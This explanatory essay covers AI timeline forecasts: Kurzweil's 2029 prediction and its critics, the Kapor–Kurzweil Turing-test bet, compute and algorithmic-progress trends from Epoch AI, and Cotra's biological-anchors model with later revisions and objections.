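Kurzweil accepted that a fast enough computer would still need the right program, and in Edge's *The Singularity* he called the software the more controversial part of his forecast. His plan in 2005 was to reverse-engineer the brain by scanning it in ever finer detail, working out what each region does and copying the principles. He argued that scanner resolution was doubling every year, that databases of scans were doubling in size about as fast, and that researchers were quickly turning the data into working models, so understanding of the brain would grow exponentially too. But as AI Impacts points out, he never measured this progress in years or compared it with the progress of hardware. He calculated when the hardware would be ready, but the number of years he allowed after that was only a judgment.

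Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked this step in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that human-level software would require a deep scientific understanding of how people think, and that such understanding does not grow exponentially. They described a "complexity brake", in which progress gets harder because the more closely scientists study a natural system, the more special cases and interacting parts they find, and the more elaborate their theories have to become. Allen and Greaves also denied that the law of accelerating returns was a law, since past trends can stop. They expected people still to be wondering at the end of the century whether the Singularity was near.

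Kurzweil replied in the same magazine. He answered the complaint about laws by noting that the behavior of a gas is predictable even though the path of each molecule is not, and said a technology with thousands of competing developers might be predictable in the same way. He answered the complexity brake by arguing that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks, because the instructions for it have to fit in the genome. He calculated that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, perhaps half of which concerns the brain. In his view, the brain's apparent complexity comes from repeating a few patterns an enormous number of times and then learning from experience.

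He also argued that software was improving. On one standard planning problem, better algorithms had produced a 43,000-fold speedup over 15 years, while faster processors had contributed a factor of about 1,000. *Responses to contrarianism in AI* reproduces a 2005 passage in which he had made the general point, citing gains in the complexity, productivity and efficiency of software.

Kurzweil's argument from the genome is weaker than it sounds. The genome's size limits how much design information a person inherits, but a short set of instructions can take a very long time to decipher, especially when cells are needed to carry them out. Allen had the stronger argument about how quickly neuroscientists would understand the brain.

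AI then advanced without that understanding. The systems of the 2020s are neural networks, programs loosely modeled on brain cells. A network starts with random connection strengths and adjusts them, example by example, until its answers improve. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil recalls that researchers largely ignored this approach after 1969, when Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that single-layer networks could not solve certain problems. Networks with many layers could solve them but needed more computing than anyone could afford. By the time Minsky died in 2016, a dollar bought about 2.8 billion times as much computing as in 1969, and many-layered networks worked in practice.

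Researchers trained machines to write sentences without first discovering how the brain composes them. The complexity brake slows efforts to understand the brain, so it matters less for a method that doesn't need that understanding, though it may still matter for any abilities that training fails to produce. Kurzweil was right that cheap hardware would matter enormously, but in 2005 he was wrong about how it would lead to intelligent software.

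### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Kapor bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, runs the bet as the first of its Long Bets. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, staked $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience, through their bodies and emotions, and that a machine could not learn enough by reading. Kurzweil was counting on machines that could. Today's language models learned mostly from text, and their fluency counts against Kapor's argument, whoever wins the bet.

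Under the rules, each man names one member of a three-person committee, and those two members choose the third. The committee picks the judges and the human contestants. The judges must not know the contestants, even by reputation. Nobody taking part as a human may use machines to enhance their intelligence, whether implants or ordinary computers. The computer and the human contestants may lie about their lives.

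Each trial adds up to 24 hours of conversation, and the humanness ranking is demanding. Even if the computer were so good that the judges ranked at random, it would meet the condition only somewhat more than half the time, because it has to match or beat two of the three people. A session includes at least three trials, but Kurzweil does not say in the rules how many the computer must pass, so the committee would have to decide.

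Jones and Bergen's experiments do not meet these terms because they were much shorter and their judges compared the machine with only one person. The bet would allow the persona that raised GPT-4.5's success rate, since candidates may invent their histories, but keeping up an invented life is harder for two hours than for five minutes. The experiments resemble the disputed passes Kurzweil described in 1990. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed in 2014, Kurzweil found it lacking and posted a transcript of his conversation with it, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

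A machine also has to hide abilities that exceed a human's. Kurzweil points out in the 2024 book that a candidate that instantly solved any mathematical problem would reveal that it was a machine. AI companies have little commercial reason to train their systems to hide such abilities, so Kurzweil could lose the bet even if a machine can do almost everything an educated person can.

The bet remains open. Kurzweil or any committee member can call for a session before the final one in 2029 if they find the money for it. Barnett (2020) posted the question on the forecasting website Metaculus, where by October 2025 users gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

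### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil often cites his record as a reason to trust the date. In a 2017 interview with Fortune, he said that he had made 147 predictions in the late 1990s about the year 2009, that 86% were correct and that 78% were correct to the exact year. He therefore counted about a dozen predictions as correct although their timing was off. Asked for a failure, he named self-driving cars by 2009, but added that the prediction was "not completely wrong" because experimental ones existed.

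Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier analyzed the database of AI predictions, asked volunteers to grade the 1999 book instead. Their verdicts on its predictions for 2009 were split about evenly between right and wrong, which Armstrong considered a good result for forecasts made ten years ahead. He divided the book's predictions for 2019 into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false.

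Much of the gap between Kurzweil's 86% and the volunteers' figure of about half probably comes from the loose wording of the predictions. In grading his own work, Kurzweil could decide what a vague sentence meant and count a prototype as a success where other readers expected a product on sale. The volunteers had less reason to be generous. They also used Armstrong's division of the text rather than Kurzweil's, so the two percentages don't cover exactly the same claims.

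The fall in accuracy between the predictions for 2009 and those for 2019 matters more here, because the 2029 forecast comes from the same book and reaches ten years further. It is a reason to give the exact year little weight, though the direction of the trend could still be right. If human-level AI arrived in 2034, Kurzweil would have been off by five years, but much closer than anyone who had expected it to take a century.

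### What is supposed to happen in 2029

Kurzweil's predicted date has changed less than his description of what will happen by then. In 1999 and 2005, he predicted that a computer would pass a Turing test. On Science Friday in June 2024, he said that his 1999 prediction had covered both the test and AGI, "where basically a computer can do anything a human can do". He has always treated a rigorous Turing test as a measure of general intelligence, so he may see no difference between the two. But the success of chatbots in short tests has shown that a computer can imitate a person without being able to do a person's work.

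That same month, Marcus took a new interview with Kurzweil to mean that he had moved his prediction from 2029 to perhaps 2032. Kurzweil corrected him in the email in which he set the standard at an educated human's abilities. Marcus published the correction, praised Kurzweil for keeping to his position and repeated his own prediction that AGI would not arrive by 2029.

Four months later, Kurzweil described a much harder standard. In an October 2024 conversation also transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates*, he said that human-level AI in 2029 would be comparable to or better than any human at anything humans do. That would include writing poetry as well as the best poets, which the email had treated as a higher bar. TWiT, a podcast network, quotes another of his descriptions, "what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time".

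AI could easily meet these standards years apart. A system as capable as an educated person at every mental task might write competent verse and sound legal advice without rivaling the leading poet or lawyer. At the end of 2029, the forecast could therefore be right by the standard in the email to Marcus and wrong by the one in the October interview. Kurzweil reasonably complains that people also make the standard harder once AI meets it. His example is Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT, who said in October 2014 that describing the content of an image would need another cycle of basic research. According to Kurzweil, Poggio put the ability at least two decades away. Google showed a system that could do it the next month, and Poggio then questioned whether the ability was real intelligence.

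In a podcast interview in January 2026, Kurzweil kept the 2029 date and the stricter standard, defining AGI as expert performance in thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights from them. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as saying of Elon Musk's forecast of AGI in 2026 that there would be "a lot of things that remind us of AGI", but that people would not yet be convinced. In September 2026 the Hungarian news site itmania.hu (2026) reported that he still expected human-level AI around 2029.

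## Moore's law and the growth of computing power

Kurzweil's forecast depends on computing getting cheaper, but most of the recent growth in AI's computing power came from companies spending more. Strictly, Moore's law describes only the number of transistors on a chip, but people often use the term for three other trends too: the amount of calculation a dollar buys, the compute used to train the largest AI models, and algorithmic progress.

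### Transistors per chip

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, wrote in *Electronics* magazine that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year. He expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he lowered the rate to a doubling every two years, and that version has held up well. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and the H100, an AI chip from NVIDIA, had 80 billion in 2022, an average of one doubling every two years. Part of the increase came from making chips bigger. The H100 has nearly 70 times the area of the 1971 chip, and current equipment can't print a much larger single chip.

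For about three decades, transistors became faster as they became smaller, an effect that Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues described in 1974. A transistor's power use is roughly proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. If engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former size, C falls to 0.7 of its former value. Under Dennard scaling, V also falls to 0.7 of its former value, and f rises by a factor of 1.4. Each transistor then uses about half as much power and takes up half the area, so a chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors, all switching 40% faster, without using more power.

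Dennard scaling ended around 2005. Engineers could no longer cut the voltage much, because at very low voltages transistors leak current even when they are off. If the voltage stays fixed, by the same calculation the chip uses twice the power, and the extra heat is hard to remove. Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock speeds, and programs that carry out one instruction after another began to speed up more slowly than before.

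### Calculation per dollar

AI avoided much of this problem because training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and many of those operations can happen at once. An AI chip has thousands of simple arithmetic units that work in parallel. The H100 runs at less than 2 billion cycles per second, slower than a good desktop processor from 2005, but performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second.

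Designers also found that neural networks work well with less precise numbers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, which leaves little room for further gains of this kind.

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, a doubling every 1.7 years. The measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it handles, so lower precision alone doesn't raise it. Performance per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then at a rate close to doubling each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The period is a weak basis for a long forecast because one new generation of chips dominated it. Since the early 2010s, performance per dollar has doubled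 about every 2.5 years.

A longer history of NVIDIA's products supports the slower rate. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that peak speed doubled every 1.4 to 1.7 years, depending on the number format, while release prices doubled about every five years. Those figures imply that performance per dollar doubled every 2 to 2.5 years. Memory size and speed doubled only about every 3.3 years, which matters because arithmetic units sit idle when data arrives too slowly.

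Calculation per dollar has grown at about the pace of Moore's law. Specialized chips kept the old rate of improvement going after Dennard scaling ended, but they didn't greatly increase it.

### Compute for the largest models

The compute used to train the largest models has grown much faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that it has grown fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, with a plausible range of fourfold to sixfold. Fivefold growth means a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Recent figures are less certain because companies disclose little about their newest models.

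Chip sales are a broader measure of computing power, since the same chips also run finished models for customers. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find this slowdown statistically significant, and it may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips.

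Differences in doubling time have a large effect over a decade. Doubling every two years gives five doublings in ten years, or a 32-fold increase, while doubling every nine months gives 13.3 doublings, or about a 10,000-fold increase.

### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure than hardware progress, and estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of twofold to sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, collects three estimates near the middle of that range, including Epoch AI's finding that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year, and a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

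The third estimate comes from prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with leading models fell five- to tenfold a year. Part of that fall came from competition between sellers and cheaper hardware. When the researchers used only open models, to limit the effect of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining fall was about threefold a year.

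Other definitions of algorithmic progress give very different estimates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls, and averages the results using subjective weights. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds training data and model size fixed, which excludes any gains from better data, and finds only about a 1.6-fold improvement a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and finds reductions in compute ranging from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold a year, but warns that the method is unreliable.

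Algorithmic progress also depends partly on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examined an earlier estimate that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient in a decade, and could account for a gain of about 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023 models. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of the gain it measured came from replacing networks that read text one word at a time with transformers, the design behind today's language models. The advantage of transformers grows with compute, so companies gained efficiency partly because they were training bigger models. If compute grows more slowly, measured algorithmic progress may slow too.

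| Trend | Growth per year | Doubling time | Increase after ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1.4× | 2 years | 32× |
| Calculation per dollar, AI chips since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | about 54× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | about 10,000× |
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | about 10 million× |
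| Algorithmic progress, middling estimate | 3× | 7.6 months | about 59,000× |

### Spending as the main driver

The growth of effective compute is the product of three rates:

*growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in calculation per dollar × algorithmic progress*

According to Epoch AI, the cost of training a leading model has risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold annual gain in calculation per dollar gives 5.2, close to the measured fivefold annual growth in training compute, though the match is partly coincidental because the rates cover different periods. If better algorithms triple the effect of that compute each year, effective compute grows about 16-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for just under half of that growth, better algorithms for two-fifths, and cheaper calculation for only about a seventh.

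The computing power of AI chips sold has also grown mostly because buyers spent more. In the first quarter of 2023, buyers spent about $3.8 billion, in 2025 dollars, on the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks. In the last quarter of 2025 they spent about $60 billion, a 16-fold increase. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the same period, so buyers got about 40 times as much computing power.

Spending on AI chips can't grow this fast for long. If sales of computing power kept doubling every nine months for ten years, and calculation per dollar improved by 49% a year, spending would still have to rise about 190-fold. It would go from $240 billion a year ($60 billion a quarter) to about $46 trillion, more than a third of what the world now produces in a year.

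### Money and the limits of a growing share

Money is already a constraint on the growth of computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the big cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and that total investment in AI chips and data centers was approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion, almost 1% of world output. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings or raise outside money.

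The leading AI companies have been able to increase their computing power faster than the industry because they started with a small share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the chip industry, unless the world more than doubled its investment every year. Epoch AI thinks such investment would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

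The world's installed AI computing capacity also limits how long training runs can keep growing faster than it does. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimated that a leading run occupied about 2.5% of that capacity. If runs grew fivefold a year and capacity 2.3-fold, a single run would need all of it in less than five years.

### Can scaling continue to 2030?

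In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be feasible by then. This would exceed GPT-4's training compute by the same factor that GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. GPT-2, released in 2019, wrote only rudimentary text. Epoch AI assessed technical feasibility and left open whether companies would pay for such a run.

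| Constraint | Estimated supply by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Power across linked US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20–400 million H100s | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments) | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
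| Delays within the training process | Not applicable | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

The last limit exists because training proceeds in steps, and each step must wait for the one before it. Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips.

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a 2030 training run from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips using 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times more energy-efficient, that less precise arithmetic would double the efficiency again, and that the run would last three times as long. Together, these assumptions reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need roughly 200 times as much power as Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts.

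The overall forecast has held up well so far. Training compute has grown slightly faster than the fourfold rate. Fourfold growth from Grok 4's 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in mid-2025 would reach the target in late 2029. The largest data centers are approaching one gigawatt. The biggest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI finds the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

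The assumption about longer runs looks weaker. Epoch AI attributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and it expected them to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. Much longer runs make little sense because better chips and methods arrive before they finish. But *AI in 2030* cites reports that run lengths had already settled at around two months. If the 2030 run were that short and the other assumptions held, it would need about 17 gigawatts, far more than any single site in the 2024 analysis could supply. A company would have to link sites across the country or find larger gains in efficiency.

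Chips have also been a more immediate problem than the ranking suggested. According to Epoch AI, the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025 were advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the chip with data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. The 2024 analysis had identified both as constraints on chip supply at the time, but projected that manufacturers' planned expansion would relieve them by 2030.

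In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI was more pessimistic than in its earlier study. It argued that investors would wait to see the returns from one generation of data centers before paying for a much larger one, and that the wait would get longer. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a large data center takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four or five. The essay estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay, which would push a trillion-dollar computing cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

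This slowdown has not yet appeared at the leading companies. The essay put the growth of OpenAI's compute at 2.2-fold a year, based on its spending. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. The essay also forecast Meta's Hyperion data center for late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects the site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. The argument concerns clusters much larger than today's, so these estimates don't refute it.

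Data may become scarce sooner. *AI in 2030* says developers could plausibly exhaust publicly available text before 2027. They can also train on images, video and AI-generated material, such as worked solutions to problems with checkable answers. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that this probably won't be enough. It says training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so an increase like the one in the six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. It concludes that if AI hasn't reached some crucial level of ability by around 2030, getting there could take decades more. On either view, growth over the next few years is much easier to predict than growth in the 2030s.

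### From compute to ability

More compute has generally made AI better, but the relationship is loose. *AI in 2030* reports that training compute accounts for about 45% of the variation in models' scores on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. GPT-4.5, one of the first models known to exceed GPT-4's scale, drew disappointment in February 2025, according to the news site Transformer. Its benchmark scores had improved about as much as the trend predicted for its extra compute, so some of the disappointment came from people expecting more than that.

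Progress can also speed up without any change in the growth of training compute. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index of ability, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason in this way. Training compute grew about fivefold a year throughout. The new models used more compute to answer each question, but they also depended on a better training method, and nobody could have predicted from trends in computing power when that method would be invented.

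Extrapolating compute works best for tasks on which AI has already begun to improve. *AI in 2030* gave "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as an example of a task on which scaling had not yet helped much. By September 2026 OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so the lack of visible progress was poor evidence that the ability was far away. Other missing abilities could still take much longer than the growth of compute suggests.

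Even a perfect forecast of computing power would not give a date for human-level AI, because nobody knows how much computing power it requires. Researchers have tried to estimate the amount from the human brain and from evolution, but their estimates vary widely.

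## Models that calculate a date from computing power

Early forecasts that estimated the required computing power from the human brain predicted a single year for the arrival of human-level AI. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the same reasoning to give a probability for every year, with a median around 2050. Much of the later debate has been about why that date now looks too late.

### The brain as a yardstick

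Moravec predicted in 1988 that a $1,000 computer would match the human brain by 2030, assuming that the brain performs about 10<sup>13</sup> calculations per second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) raised this estimate to 10<sup>14</sup>, the retina-based figure that Kurzweil later borrowed. Despite the higher estimate, he expected the hardware slightly sooner, "in cheap machines in the 2020s", because computers had been improving faster than he had assumed.

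Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialized chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of about one thirtieth. This is weak support for the estimate because nobody had independently measured that efficiency.

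Moravec's hardware forecast was right. By Kurzweil's figures, $1,000 first bought 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second around 2022. But a computer of that speed did not have human-level intelligence, because the programs that came closest to it had to be trained on machines costing many millions of dollars. The economist Robin Hanson had anticipated this problem in a published exchange with Moravec (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). He pointed out that if the typical researcher's computer set the pace of AI research, a laboratory could speed up progress by firing most of its staff and giving the rest supercomputers. AI companies have since made their largest advances by concentrating computing power in a few enormous training runs, so the price of a personal computer was the wrong trend to use for predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

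Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, returned to Moravec's question for Open Philanthropy, consulting more than 30 experts and comparing four methods:

- Count the brain's signals. Between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> of them cross the connections between neurons each second. If imitating each one takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain is worth 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second.
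- Scale up from parts of the brain that researchers have already imitated, as Moravec did.
- Work out a ceiling from energy. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second.
- Compare the brain's internal communication with a computer's. Carlsmith considered this method the least developed.

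Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is probably enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10<sup>21</sup>. A single H100 chip runs at about 10<sup>15</sup>. If he is right, the hardware to run a human-level mind probably exists, but the amount of computing power needed to train one is still uncertain.

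### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate that training compute in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", defined as AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research.

She began by asking how much compute it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. Her answers came from several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and she weighted them by how plausible she found them:

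- **A human lifetime (5%).** A brain running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Cotra adjusted this upward because AI learns less efficiently than a child.
- **Evolution (10%).** The nervous systems of all animals, mostly tiny worms, have performed about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP since they first appeared.
- **The genome (10%).** The model has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.
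- **A brain-sized neural network (65%).** The model takes about as much compute to run as a brain, and learns the way neural networks learned in 2020.

The remaining 10%, as Epoch AI explains in its summary, covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The neural-network anchor came in three versions, which differ in how long the model must act before it finds out how well it did. Someone balancing a broom gets feedback in under a second, while someone running a company may wait months. Cotra called this interval the horizon length. It is a different quantity from the time horizon, which measures the tasks an AI can already complete. The calculation is:

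*training compute = FLOP per second to run the model × seconds per training example × number of examples*

Cotra's middle values were roughly 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second to run the model and 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> training examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, the size of the run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030. If each lasts a day, training takes nearly 100,000 times as much.

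Three trends then close the gap between what training needs and what a developer can afford. Better methods reduce the need, which Cotra expected to halve every two to three years. Calculation gets cheaper, with FLOP per dollar doubling about every two and a half years. And companies spend more on their largest run, until it costs around 1% of the output of the largest economy. The probability for a given year *t* follows from one rule:

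*chance of arrival by year t = chance that (need with 2020 methods ÷ improvement in methods by t) ≤ (spending in t × FLOP per dollar in t)*

A made-up example with two anchors shows how the rule works. The low anchor gets a 60% weight and the high anchor 30%, with the remaining 10% for the chance that both are far too low. Within each anchor's range, every power of ten is equally likely. Methods are assumed to become ten times more efficient each decade.

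| | Start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $10 million | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| FLOP per dollar | 10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Affordable compute, in FLOP | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>28</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Remaining need, low anchor | 10<sup>27</sup>–10<sup>31</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup>–10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup>–10<sup>29</sup> |
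| Remaining need, high anchor | 10<sup>31</sup>–10<sup>41</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup>–10<sup>40</sup> | 10<sup>29</sup>–10<sup>39</sup> |
| Chance of arrival | 0% | 30% | 63% |

After ten years, the affordable 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP covers half of the low anchor's range, which gives half of its 60%, or 30%. After twenty years, the affordable computing power covers all of the low range and a tenth of the high one, which brings the total to 63%. With steady growth in between, the median falls about 14 years after the start. If methods improved a hundredfold each decade instead of tenfold, the median would fall after about 11 years. If the low anchor required ten times as much computing power, the median would come only about three years later, but real anchors can be wrong by factors of millions.

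Cotra's own inputs gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. The median was 2040 with inputs she considered aggressive and 2090 with conservative ones. These are dates by which someone could afford to train such an AI, which could be some years before anyone does.

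### Cotra's later dates

Cotra has since moved her forecast earlier several times, though she has rarely used the same milestone twice.

| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Transformative AI | 50% by about 2050 |
| August 2022 | Transformative AI, with a lower bar | 50% by about 2040 |
| November 2023 | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs | 50% by about 2036 |
| October 2025 | AI better than any expert at every task done remotely by computer | Probably in the early 2030s |
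| 2026 | AI and robots that need no human labor to keep expanding | More likely than not by about 2036 |

Cotra's 2022 revision came mostly from rethinking what AI would have to do. She had assumed that a transformative model must automate science in general. She now thought that automating AI research might be enough, since AI researchers working ten times faster could finish a decade of remaining work in a year. Programming also gives quick feedback, which made the versions of the neural-network anchor that require less compute more plausible. She also corrected a mistake about hardware, as a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much compute as she had assumed.

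The 2023 figure comes from *AI Timelines*, a written debate among Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues. Cotra gave the 2025 forecast in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she put the chance of near-complete automation of AI research within the year at 10%. A month later she wrote that the software forecasts she had published alongside that estimate already felt "much too conservative".

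Cotra's newest date, given in Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, is for the hardest milestone, when machines could run the mines, chip factories and power plants they depend on even if every human died. In 2023 she had expected AI to be capable only of remote office work by about that year. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives a median of 50 years for the same milestone. He expects robots to take decades to become as dexterous, durable and cheap to repair as a human body.

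### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in a December 2021 essay that no comparison with biology could have produced a useful date. Brains and AI programs work differently, so the amount of calculation in one is a poor guide to the amount needed in the other. His analogy was that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

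Yudkowsky also expected progress to come from new ideas, which don't reduce the compute requirement at a steady rate. Alexander compares this to flight. People could not build a working airplane in 1900 but could in 1920, and a trend in engine prices would not have shown the difference. Yudkowsky thought 2050 was too late because, if existing methods needed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

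Cotra and her colleagues pointed out that their method would also have given a date around 2050 if applied in earlier years, and they took this stability as a good sign. In Astral Codex Ten's paraphrase, Yudkowsky replied that someone would publish a similar estimate two years before the end of the world, still "showing that AGI is 30 years away".

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered that Yudkowsky was attacking assumptions the report did not make. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits. If repeating all the calculation in evolution would be enough to produce intelligence, then the requirement is no higher than that, and a better method can only bring the date forward. This argument defends the late end of the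 forecast well, but it defends the median much less well, because the median depends on how Cotra weighted anchors that lie many powers of ten apart.

In another defense, a commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* argued that the framework assumes very little, because someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can enter a higher requirement and a different rate of decline. That is true, but it supports part of Yudkowsky's case, because the brain no longer constrains the date if users can replace the brain-based requirement with their own.

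So far, AI has improved mainly through more compute and steadily better methods, as Cotra assumed, without the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. But he was right that the 2050s would probably prove too late a forecast for human-level AI. The unadjusted lifetime anchor was clearly too low, since Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute to train and is not human-level AI. No one can yet test the higher anchors in this way.

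### When AI speeds up AI research

Cotra treated better methods and cheaper chips as trends that would continue at a set pace. Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, made them depend on AI itself in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). His model runs as a loop:

1. Companies buy compute and improve their methods, which increases the effective compute of the largest training run.
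2. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in AI research and in the wider economy.
3. The automated work adds to human research on both software and chips, and profits attract more investment.
4. Faster research raises effective compute again.

The loop runs more slowly because each improvement takes more research than the last and because tasks that AI can't do become bottlenecks. Suppose a research project consists of equally long tasks and AI does its share instantly. If AI does half of them, the same staff can finish twice as fast. If it does 90%, they can finish ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration therefore comes when AI can do nearly all the tasks. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would go from being able to do 20% of mental tasks, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

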